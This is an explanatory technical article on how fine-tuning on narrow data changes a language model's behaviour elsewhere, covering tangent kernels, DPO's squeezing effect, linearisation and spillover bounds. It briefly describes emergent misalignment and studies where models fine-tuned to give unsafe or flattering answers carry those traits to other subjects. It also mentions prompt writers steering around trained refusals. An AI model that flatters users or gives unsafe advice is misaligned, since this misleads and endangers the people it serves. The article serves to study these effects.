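# How fine-tuning on narrow data changes a language model's behaviour elsewhere

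## What fine-tuning changes, and what "landscape" means

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples or rewards. Developers use it to turn a general language model, which at first can only continue a text, into a chat assistant, and then to teach that assistant a house style, a programming language or the habit of refusing certain requests. It costs far less than the original training. But training on narrow data, meaning data confined to one task, subject or style, can also change how a model answers unrelated prompts, in ways nobody can fully predict. Such a change, on inputs the developers did not mean to affect, is called spillover. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful or incorrect examples starts to behave harmfully in general.

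### From weights to words

A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are not divided into separate blocks for subjects such as cooking and tax law.

The network works in layers, and for each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) studies Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each of which produces 1,152 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a 1,152-dimensional space. Some directions in that space correspond to recognisable concepts, such as French text or a polite refusal, and are called features. Networks appear to hold more features than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles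 to each other, and some overlap. To identify features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

The model uses its last activations to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. These probabilities are the output distribution. In an invented example, a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model can start its answer with only "It", "Seven" or "Great" (as in "Great question!"). If their logits are 3, 2 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

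Now suppose the training example answers "Seven minutes." The loss measures how badly the model predicted that answer. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, here about 1.4, and it would fall to zero if the model were certain of "Seven". The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little the other way:

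Δθ = −η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write out the pressure this puts on the logits, and it is just the gap between the target and the current distribution. "Seven" gets a push upward of 0.76, "It" a push downward of 0.67, and "Great" a push downward of 0.09. Only the egg question enters the sum. But the step carries out those pushes by changing weights that every other prompt uses too.

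### How SFT, reinforcement learning and LoRA change weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats this step over a set of example answers, adding up the loss for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no example answers. The model writes its own, a person or program scores them, and the step makes high-scoring answers more probable. The two methods look further apart than they are. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, give a form that covers a broad class of such updates:

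g = Σ aₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t and aₜ is that token's weight. In SFT the tokens come from the dataset and every aₜ equals 1. In the usual kind of RL the model generates the tokens, and all tokens in an answer share a single aₜ, which depends on the answer's score and can be negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this as a real difference between the methods, since RL pushes probability away from poor answers while SFT only reinforces the answers in its dataset.

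SFT can even be rewritten as RL. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the implied reward, which is zero for every answer except the example. For the example, it is one divided by the probability the model already gave that answer, so an answer the model would almost never have written earns a very large reward. This fits the results in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared the two methods at similar performance on a new task. RL tended towards solutions close to the original model, as measured by KL divergence (how much one probability distribution differs from another), while SFT could end up arbitrarily far away. Many RL set-ups also reduce the reward by an explicit penalty for KL divergence.

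LoRA is a choice about which numbers to train, and it works with either method. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + γBA

B and A are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the smallest version (rank 1) trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning in SFT on small and medium datasets, and in RL even at rank 1. Freezing the original weights does little to protect old behaviour, because the network adds BA to W on every prompt, whatever the subject.

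Fine-tuning seems to make small changes throughout the network rather than add a separate part to it. Shen and colleagues found that, after rounding to 16-bit precision, SFT left 8.1% of the weights in the model Qwen3-8B unchanged, while RL left 77.2% unchanged. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the SFT run started from the raw pretrained model and the RL run from the SFT model. The RL figure is also partly an effect of the rounding, as *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues, because RL moves many weights by amounts too small to show up in 16-bit numbers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from RL training, describes one such update as "a diffuse field of tiny shifts". No weight in that run moved by even 1% of the typical spread of the original weights, and LoRA's total movement was about a seventh of full fine-tuning's. A diffuse change in weights could still have a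 very specific effect on behaviour.

### Three things called a landscape

Writers on fine-tuning talk about landscapes constantly, and they mean at least three different things.

In the loss landscape, a location is a complete setting of the weights, and the height is the training error, or loss, there. A minimum is a point with no lower ground nearby, and the region around it is a basin. Sharpness is the curvature in the direction where the surface curves most, which *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. Fine-tuning moves the model through this landscape without reshaping it, because the dataset and the network's design fix the height at every location. Each dataset has its own surface, so the same change in weights can alter the loss a lot on one dataset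 and only a little on another. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) plotted the loss around a Llama-3 8B model before and after LoRA training. On the paper's own measure of structure, the plots for general instruction data differed by 72%, and those for harmful content by only 13%. The plots show two directions out of billions, so they are a rough guide at best.

Other writers use "landscape" to mean the output distribution, where each possible answer to a given prompt is a location and its probability is the height. Fine-tuning does change this landscape, for example by making "Seven" more likely and "Great" less likely. The text moves through it as the model picks one token after another, while the weights stay fixed.

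The third landscape is the arrangement of concepts in activation space. A conversation moves through this space without changing the weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked this movement and found that conversations about coding or writing stayed in the region of the usual assistant character, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI drifted furthest from it. Fine-tuning changes where a given text falls in the space. Chopra's measurements suggest that this change is easy to miss. After SFT on 2,000 logic examples, activations in a late layer kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals (1 means the same direction), while the similarity of the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from them fell to 0.56. Some of that drop may come from the autoencoder itself, because Google had trained it on the original model and its features switch on only above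 a threshold.

Fine-tuning moves the weights across the loss landscape, which changes the model's activations and output probabilities. A sentence like "fine-tuning pushed the model into a bad basin" could be a claim about weights or behaviour, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### A new rule, or a tilt in shared tendencies?

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a chatty model on 2,000 cooking questions, each with a one-sentence answer. What has the model acquired?

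On the rule picture, the model has learned to do Y in situation X, which here means being brief when the question is about cooking. It gives a short answer about poaching eggs but answers a question about a late tax return at its usual length. Some cases may be doubtful, such as which wine goes with trout, but answers to questions clearly unrelated to cooking stay the same, however much more the model is trained on recipes. A change in weights that has an effect only when cooking features are active could produce this behaviour, so the network need not contain a written rule.

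In the shared-tendency picture, the training has changed a tendency that affects answers in many situations, perhaps a general one towards brevity. The tax answer should then get shorter too, though probably by less than the egg answer, and it should keep getting shorter as the cooking answers do. The model might also pick up other habits that usually accompany brevity, such as dropping caveats or sounding curt.

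The training data don't determine which of these happens, because a model that is brief everywhere and one that is brief only about food have exactly the same loss on 2,000 cooking questions. Something else must determine the outcome, and there is some reason to expect it to favour the broader change. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, point out that when every example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by encoding that theme all the time. They ran ordinary web text through a model before and after training it on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens and found that it decoded to words like "culinary". When they amplified this difference while the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the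 model wrote about baking cakes. Removing the difference made the models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents and, in two out of three, better at predicting unrelated text. This is good evidence of a general bias inside the network, but weaker evidence about behaviour, since prompting without the amplification often failed to reveal the training subject.

An older experiment comes closer to the cooking example. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) took models that had only learned to continue text and tuned them on a single task, such as producing recipes from titles. Llama-2-7B tuned on recipes then answered many other kinds of requests. A judge preferred its answers to those of a normally trained assistant 14.6% of the time, against 2.4% for the untuned model. Tuning on chess games, however, produced almost no general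 improvement. Models tuned on a single task also kept the style of their training data only for requests similar to it. Hewitt and colleagues got a comparable effect without further training by making three hand-written adjustments to the untuned model's probabilities that slowly raised the chance of stopping, penalised repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 words. These adjustments were the same for every prompt, and the win rate was 24.4%.

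Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, put the question into numbers. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, cooking among them. The relation came out close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is the trait's rate inside the training subject, p_out its rate outside, and Φ⁻¹ the probit function, which converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a rate of 50% inside goes with 31% outside, and 84% with 54%. The rule picture predicts a slope β of zero. In all 14 pairs of subjects that they plotted for ordinary fine-tuning, the outside rate climbed with the inside rate, and one line per pair fitted the models together well (R² of at least 0.9). For flattery, the rates inside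 and outside were nearly equal. That is strong support for the shared-tendency picture, at least for traits this general, but the slope isn't a constant of nature. When OLMo-3-7B trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports, its rate of unsafe cooking advice barely moved.

### Behaviours as attractors

Some people who write prompts, and try to break models with them, picture the landscape more loosely. They think of a conversation as a point in a space of meanings. Each token moves the point, and certain behaviours pull it towards them, such as being helpful, replying in the user's language, or refusing a dangerous request. In this picture, fine-tuning digs wells that the conversation tends to fall into, and a clever prompt either steers around a well or sets up a context in which it disappears.

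The landscape is a useful intuition, and one way to make it precise is to treat the whole text so far as the state. The usual account leaves this out, so the landscape seems to change each time the model recomputes its probabilities for the next token. With the weights fixed, the same text always yields the same next-token probabilities, so the landscape stays the same and only the position on it changes. "Attractor" can then have its ordinary mathematical meaning, a set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applies a similar test to the characters that models play, based on whether a model tends to reach a character and then tends to stay in it.

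Clusters in a model's activations are not enough to show that it has dynamical attractors. *There are walls in language models*, a report of informal experiments, found that activations group by type of response, with gaps between the groups, and that forcing a model across a gap flips its behaviour. The report still concluded that the groups were not dynamical attractors.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, went further towards a real test. They had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, and treated a numerical summary of each reply as the state and one turn as a step. Conversations began in a shared region and drifted apart into areas typical of each model. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with new random seeds, and the models still separated when the debaters had neutral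 roles. Their main score is less persuasive. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by one model's own spread, and they read any value above 1 as separation. But that average includes both models' spreads, so the score can't fall below 1, and two models whose endpoints had equal spread and overlapped completely would score 2. Four of the eight models they list scored under 2.

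For the model with the terse cooking answers, a testable version might treat the length of the latest reply as the state and one turn as the step. An experimenter would start the same conversations, some about food and some not, with the model before and after fine-tuning, ask once for a long answer in each, and count the turns until the replies shrink again. If fine-tuning has made brevity an attractor, the tuned model should return to short replies sooner than the original, and from more starting points. If it does so only in conversations about food, the rule picture fits better. If the replies stay long after one request, the training changed where conversations start but didn't create an attractor.

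## How one gradient step changes the answers to other prompts

A gradient step that makes "Seven" a more likely answer to the egg question also changes the model's answers about roast chicken and late tax returns, because all these answers depend on the same weights. If the step is small, a short formula gives the size of each change. Ren and Sutherland derived a version for language models, so a researcher can, in principle, calculate how a single step changes the answers to other prompts.

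### One step as a product of three factors

We want to know how much one gradient step on a training prompt x and its example answer y changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt x′. We write π(x′) for the model's probabilities on x′, one for each token in the vocabulary. To begin with, we assume that every answer is a single token.

For a small step, the change in log π(x′) is roughly its sensitivity to each weight times the distance that weight moved, summed over all the weights. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate η. The weights affect the probabilities only through the logits, so the sensitivity splits into two matrices. A(x′) records how the log-probabilities respond to the logits. J(x′), the Jacobian, is the table of how much each logit changes when each weight changes slightly. The movement of the weights splits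 in a similar way, into −η J(x)ᵀ G(x, y), where G lists how fast the loss rises with each logit on the training prompt. Multiplying everything together gives

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y), where K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

G comes from the training example and equals the current probabilities minus the target. The minus sign at the front of the formula reverses G, which gives the pushes already worked out for the egg question, up for "Seven" and down for the other two words. Once the model is nearly certain of "Seven", G is close to zero, and further steps on that example barely change the model's answers to any prompt.

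K is the tangent kernel, which links the update on one prompt to the change on the other. Each entry pairs a token on x′ with a token on x, multiplies their scores' sensitivities to each weight, and adds up the products. A weight that affects only one of the prompts contributes nothing. If the entry is large and positive, a weight change that raises the token's score on the egg question also raises the paired token's score on the chicken question. If the entry is negative, the paired token's score falls. K therefore measures how similar two prompts are to the model at its current weights, and it can be large even for prompts that look unrelated to a person.

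A adjusts for what the model already predicts on x′ by subtracting the probability-weighted average logit change from each individual change, because raising every logit equally would not change the probabilities. When the model is almost sure of its answer to x′, the log-probability of that answer barely changes, but the log-probabilities of unlikely answers can change a lot. A token's probability could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and someone reading the model's answers would probably not notice.

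Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the formula on LeNet, a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. They took one gradient step towards the label 4 on an image of a 4. This raised the probability of the label 4 for another image of a 4, and also for an image of a 9, because the network processes 4s and 9s similarly. The predictions for a 0 barely changed. Ren (2025) explains the method at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and mentions that the demonstration used a large learning rate to make the differences visible, so the sizes of the changes aren't typical of a normal step.

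The effect also builds up over a whole training run. When shown a 4, the trained network gave 9 a noticeably higher probability than most other wrong digits, and the pairs 3 and 5, and 5 and 8, behaved similarly. The confusion stays limited because the training data also contain correctly labelled 9s, which counteract it. A narrow fine-tuning set, such as 2,000 cooking questions, has no examples that would correct a change in the answer about taxes.

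### A worked example

A logistic model with three inputs and three weights is small enough to check by hand. It adds up the inputs times their weights to get a single logit, and converts that into the probability p of label 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

All the weights start at zero, so p is 0.50 for every input. The model takes one gradient step with learning rate 1 on the input (1,1,0) with label 1. The target minus the prediction is 0.5, and each weight changes by that difference times its input, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5, 0).

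The training input's new logit is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. The input (1,0,1) shares one active feature with it, so its logit is 0.5 and its probability is 0.62. The input (0,0,1) shares none, so its probability stays at 0.50. The probability for (−1,0,1) would fall to 0.38, although no example trained the model to lower a probability.

The tangent kernel K in this example is the dot product of the two inputs. For label 1, the formula reduces to η × (1 − p′) × K × (1 − p), where p′ is the old probability on the other input, and this equals K/4 here.

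| Input | K with (1,1,0) | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log p, by the formula | Actual change in log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gets the order of the changes right but overestimates their size, because a learning rate of 1 is large. With a learning rate of 0.1, it predicts a change of 0.050 on the training input, and the actual change is 0.049. Making the step 10 times smaller makes the error about 100 times smaller.

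### From single tokens to whole answers

An example answer usually has many tokens, and the probability of each one depends on those before it. During SFT, however, the model predicts every token of the example with the correct earlier tokens already in place. That lets Ren and Sutherland treat the prompt and answer as a single input and apply the same formula at each position. The change in one token of another answer is the sum of the effects from every token in the training answer:

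Δ log π at position m ≈ −η Σₗ A K G, with one term for each training token l

K now compares whole texts, each a prompt plus an answer. So the formula also covers how training on one answer to a prompt, such as "Seven minutes.", changes the probability of another, such as "About seven minutes."

To test this, they fine-tuned four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples. Each example had a preferred and a rejected answer, and SFT used only the preferred one. After every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of many other answers to 500 of the training prompts.

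The preferred answers became steadily more likely. ChatGPT's rewordings of them, the rejected answers and even random English sentences became slightly more likely at first, then less likely. The formula accounts for both the rise and the fall. At first, making the training answer more likely also makes similar texts more likely. As the model learns the answer, G shrinks and this effect fades, while the training answer's growing probability leaves less for other texts. Scrambled versions of the answers, which hardly resemble normal text, became less likely from the start.

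A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a model on the rejected answers instead, the pattern reversed, and rewordings of the rejected answers lost less probability than rewordings of the preferred ones.

By contrast, answers to other questions in the training set kept getting more likely, even as responses to an unrelated prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause a kind of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with facts or phrases from another. They measured the probabilities of texts they supplied, so the result is evidence that fine-tuning pushes a model towards such mistakes, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

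Their results also suggest that the kernel can depend more on style than on meaning. Training on an answer that ChatGPT had reworded raised the probability of other ChatGPT-written texts more than it raised the probability of the original answer, which had the same meaning. If that holds generally, an engineer who fine-tunes a model on terse recipes should worry at least as much about the model becoming terse on other prompts as about it bringing up recipes.

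### The squeezing effect

The training described so far only pushes example answers up, but some methods also push answers down. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, pushing the preferred one up and the rejected one down. Both pushes weaken as the model learns to separate the two. People who used DPO had noticed that the preferred answers, unexpectedly, often became less likely too. Ren and Sutherland found that every answer they tracked eventually became less likely, so the lost probability must have gone to answers they weren't tracking.

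Under softmax, pushing one token down lowers its logit and raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose a step of size 1 pushes down "Great" as the first word of the answer about the egg. Its logit drops from 1 to 0.09, while the logit of "It" rises by 0.67 and that of "Seven" by only 0.24. The probability of "Great" falls from 9% to 2%, and that of "It" rises from 67% to 79%. "Seven" falls from 24% to 19%, even though it was the answer the engineer wanted and the step didn't directly push it down.

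Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a simple softmax classifier with fixed features, they prove that the penalised token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the initial distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, the other tokens share the gain equally. If one token dominates, nearly all the others lose probability, and they lose more when the penalised token was already unlikely.

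A simulated classifier with 50 classes illustrates the difference. Lowering the probability of its most likely class moved that probability to a few other likely classes. Lowering the probability of a class that started at about one in 100,000 raised the top class and reduced all the others, including some that had been fairly likely. The second change was also unnecessary, since the model was already almost certain not to choose that class.

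Ordinary DPO is prone to this because its rejected answers usually come from people or other models, and the model being trained may assign them very low probability. To look for the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, whereas SFT had raised the log-probability of its target answers from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good sentence together, and Ren and Sutherland think this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

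The proof covers only an update that lowers one answer's probability, while a DPO step also raises another's. These two effects can cancel where they act on the same text, but they cancel less once the answers diverge, because each later token then follows different text. The evidence from language models still fits the theory well. More SFT before DPO, which made the predictions more peaked, caused the probabilities of the other answers to collapse faster.

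To counter the collapse, the researchers also tried training the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones during SFT, so that DPO would no longer push down very unlikely answers. This slowed the collapse, as the theory predicts. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 65% to 69% of comparisons with the ordinary one, depending on the length of DPO training. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, it won 52% to 60%. Before DPO, the same model had lost slightly more often than it won. The extra SFT data may also have helped in other ways, since this model trained on twice as many answers.

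RL can also push answers down, but the answers are seldom very unlikely because the model writes them itself. Ren and Sutherland left the usual RL methods to later work. Ren's thesis covers an extension of their analysis to one of these methods, GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Downward pushes could still do harm in GRPO, and the harmful ones often fell on the correct parts of a wrong answer. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived a version of the formula in which the reward scales the push from each answer. Tomihari also split the tangent kernel into two parts. One is the dot product of the model's last activations on the two texts, and the other covers effects through the earlier layers.

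The activation part of the kernel distinguishes poorly between contexts. If the dot product is positive, rewarding "Seven" after the egg question also raises "Seven" more than any other token after the tax question. Tomihari found that the average cosine similarity between these activations was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and even the lowest values were positive. So this part strengthens the same tokens in almost every context, and any distinction between contexts has to come from the other part. Tomihari suggests this is one reason models become more confident and less varied after RL. The models did become more confident in the experiments, but rewarding a model for its own most likely answers could have that effect even if the kernel contributed little.

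### How long the first-order account lasts

Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. The formula still works at each one, as long as the step is small and K is the kernel at that step. But a neural network's kernel changes as its weights do, so predicting the result before training requires the later kernels too, and the only sure way to find them is to do the training. The logistic model avoids this problem because its kernel depends only on the inputs. Ren also warns that the higher-order terms, which are negligible in a single step, can matter over a long run.

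In 2018, Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays fixed during training in an infinitely wide network that starts from suitable random weights. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights in a network of finite width. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) was an early test of whether language models behave this way anyway. To pass, the fine-tuned model had to stay close to its linearised version (a straight-line extrapolation from the original weights), and its gradients had to stay about the same as before fine-tuning.

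The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. Each task was phrased as a blank to fill. For a film review, for example, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" after the words "It was". On 12 of the tasks, the original kernel, with no fine-tuning, was nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned model. On eight, fine-tuning also consistently met both conditions.

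The criteria for passing were fairly generous. The linearised model had to reproduce only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. It failed at sorting questions by type, where it reached only 56% with 16 examples per label, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. It also failed on several tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, where the prompts produced awkward text. When the researchers replaced the prompts with a new output layer, the linearised model trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap had been about 3.

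Their explanation is that a model that can already nearly do the task needs only a small adjustment, which a linear approximation describes well. By that logic, the first-order account should be least reliable when the training examples are text the model would almost never have written, as they often are in experiments on harmful spillover.

Malladi and colleagues also adapted the kernel to Adam, the optimiser used in most fine-tuning, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient. The resulting kernel isn't symmetric, so learning about eggs can affect an answer about chicken more than the reverse. They also proved that, with plain gradient descent and a high enough rank, LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, provided that full fine-tuning follows its kernel. Under those conditions,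 switching to LoRA should do almost nothing to limit spillover.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the stability result to pretrained transformer decoders, the type of network behind most chatbots, if they are wide enough. Whether a particular model is wide enough has to be measured.

Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, so that training on a 4 keeps affecting 9s more than 0s. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed kernel. They calculated the digit network's kernel between 200 images throughout 1,000 passes through the data. Its size changed a great deal, but the ranking of influence mostly held after a messy start. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) reports similar early settling in a vision transformer, where the kernel between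 ten training examples hardly changed after about 200 of 800 passes. Fine-tuning begins after such a settling period, which makes the assumption more plausible there.

Calculating the kernel directly for language models took too much compute, so Ren and Sutherland estimated a lower bound on its size from the changes in probability. This bound was fairly stable, but it is weaker evidence than the digit result because they derived it from the same kind of changes that the kernel is supposed to explain.

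In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) argue that linear behaviour should be enforced rather than assumed. They added a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and proved a limit on how much the fine-tuned model can then differ from its linearised version. They tested this with LoRA on RoBERTa-base. On a grammar-judgement task, the strongest penalty cut the gap between the two models' outputs from 1.47 to 1.06, but also cut accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. A penalty one-fifth as strong cut the gap to 1.12 with almost no loss of accuracy.

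The results were less clear-cut on a second task, judging whether film reviews were positive. The gap was 2.79 without a penalty and rose to 3.40 with a weak one, even though the weights had moved less. Only the three strongest penalties brought the gap below 2.79. So a small movement in the weights doesn't guarantee linear behaviour, and the paper's title overstates these results.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test for current models in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracking the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA training on financial text. The kernels changed in size, but their cosine similarity to the starting kernels stayed above 0.99. If that figure holds, a fixed kernel describes the training well once we adjust the time scale for the change in size.

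At a cosine of 0.99, the upper limit that Wang and colleagues prove for the error is still about 14% of the largest change the fixed kernel could produce in a step. A high cosine is also easier to reach if most of the kernel's entries are positive and share a large common component, as Tomihari's activations suggest they might. Small differences between prompts could then change considerably while the cosine stays high.

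Their practical results are more convincing. They started with 1,000 examples from a specialist field such as medicine or law, and used the kernel to choose 9,000 general examples likely to help. Fine-tuning on the specialist examples alone improved Llama's average score by 0.8 points, and adding the chosen examples raised the improvement to 8.7. For Qwen, the figures were 0.9 and 5.1. The method also beat other ways of choosing data, so the gain wasn't due only to having more examples. This is good evidence that a kernel calculated near the start of training can help predict which examples will improve answers in another subject. The experiment doesn't test the kernel alone, though, because an earlier stage had already discarded general examples whose activations were far from those of the specialist ones.

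## Why a small update can still change behaviour elsewhere

Changing a model's answers to 100 questions places only a few constraints on its billions of weights. A vast number of weight settings would satisfy them all, and some of those settings surely leave every other answer unchanged.

High-dimensional geometry also seems to limit how much an update changes other behaviour. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate that if an update points in a random direction, and only d of the n directions in weight space matter to a protected behaviour, about d/n of the update's squared length falls along those d directions. With a million sensitive directions in a model of 10 billion weights, that is one part in 10,000.

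Both arguments are sound within their limits, but gradient descent doesn't change the weights in a random direction, and nothing in it favours the least disruptive solution.

### The shortest way to fit an example

The three-weight model from the worked example above shows the problem if we drop the conversion to a probability, so that the output is w·x, and use squared error. We start all the weights at zero and train on the input (1,1,0) with a target of 1.

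Any weights whose first two entries add up to 1 fit this example. Gradient descent moves the weights along the training input, so they end at (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output for the input (1,0,1) rises from 0 to 0.5, although the model was never trained on that input.

The weights (1/3, 2/3, −1/3) would have fitted the training example just as well and left the output for (1,0,1) at exactly 0. But these weights are 0.82 from the starting point, and the solution with the side effect is 0.71 away. Gradient descent from zero goes to the nearest solution. Penalising movement would make the step smaller, so the model would learn less, but the step's direction would stay the same.

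### The spillover bound

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (2026). They compared the few fine-tuning examples with an evaluation population, which can be any set of inputs whose outputs the developer cares about.

Spillover loss is half the average squared change in the model's output on the evaluation population:

Spill = ½ E‖f(x; θ̂) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

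where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ̂ for those after it. It counts every change, including improvements.

The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of weight changes that gradient descent can make at the start of fine-tuning. It consists of all linear combinations of the Jacobian's rows, with one row for each output on each training example. With m examples and k outputs per example, it has up to mk dimensions. In the three-weight model, it is the line through the origin and (1,1,0).

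The tangent-space overlap γ measures how little a weight change in the tangent space can affect outputs on the evaluation population. A weight change v of length 1 changes these outputs by an average squared amount of vᵀKv, where K is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the evaluation population. K is related to the tangent kernel, but its entries correspond to pairs of weights rather than pairs of prompts. The smallest value of vᵀKv for any v of length 1 in the tangent space is γ². If γ is well above zero, a weight change in any direction in the tangent space also changes the evaluation outputs.

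For a linear model, the bound takes three steps. Let Δ be the total change in the weights. The output for x changes by exactly J(x)Δ, so

Spill = ½ E‖J(x)Δ‖² = ½ ΔᵀKΔ

Gradient descent only adds up rows of the training Jacobian, so Δ lies in the tangent space, and ΔᵀKΔ is at least γ²‖Δ‖². Finally, the weights have to move some minimum distance to fit the examples at all. If r lists the gaps between the model's outputs and the targets, and σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can move the training outputs, then ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r‖/σ. Together,

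Spill ≥ ½ γ²‖Δ‖² ≥ ½ (γ‖r‖/σ)²

The version of the bound displayed in the paper leaves out the ½ and adds a scaling factor for the outputs, which is set to 1 here. In the three-weight model, ‖r‖ is 1, σ is √2 and γ² is ½ for the input (1,0,1). The bound is therefore 0.125, which equals the actual spillover, ½ × 0.5². For the input (0,0,1), the overlap and the spillover are both zero.

The theorem for non-linear models has the same form, with an unspecified constant in place of ½, and relies on several assumptions. Near the starting weights, the Jacobians must change by at most a constant times the distance the weights move. The rows of the training Jacobian must be linearly independent. Training must use plain gradient descent with small steps and continue until the model fits the examples exactly. The initial gaps must also be small compared with all these quantities, including γ, so when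 the overlap is small, the theorem covers only small edits.

These conditions keep the network close to its linearised version, which theorists call the lazy regime. The RoBERTa experiments of Malladi and colleagues suggest that some fine-tuning works this way. Curvature still causes two errors in the linear argument, because the path drifts out of the starting tangent space and the outputs depart from their linear prediction. Both errors shrink with the square of the gaps, while the main effect shrinks only in proportion to them, so the main effect is larger than the errors when the gaps are small enough. Awasthi and colleagues prove that training has side effects by using the fact that the weights stay close to their starting values, which earlier theorists had used to prove that training succeeds.

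The original intuition is still partly right. Awasthi and colleagues also derive the bound for linear regression on random inputs. If the training and evaluation inputs have the same covariance, the guaranteed spillover is proportional to ‖r‖² divided by the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions over which the inputs spread. If the inputs spread evenly over a million directions, the guaranteed spillover would be close to zero. But a high weight count offers little protection against spillover if the inputs that matter all lie along the same few directions.

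### Overlap, input distance and weight movement as predictors

To test the theory, the researchers trained small models on two populations of artificial inputs, A and B. Each input was a sequence of five tokens, with 80 numbers per token. They then shifted the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the models on those examples, and measured how much their outputs on B changed. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

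In one set of experiments, the inputs from each of two populations lay close to their own six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when no directions were shared to 0.1555 when all six were shared. In a model with one attention layer followed by a small network, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The measured tangent-space overlap also rose.

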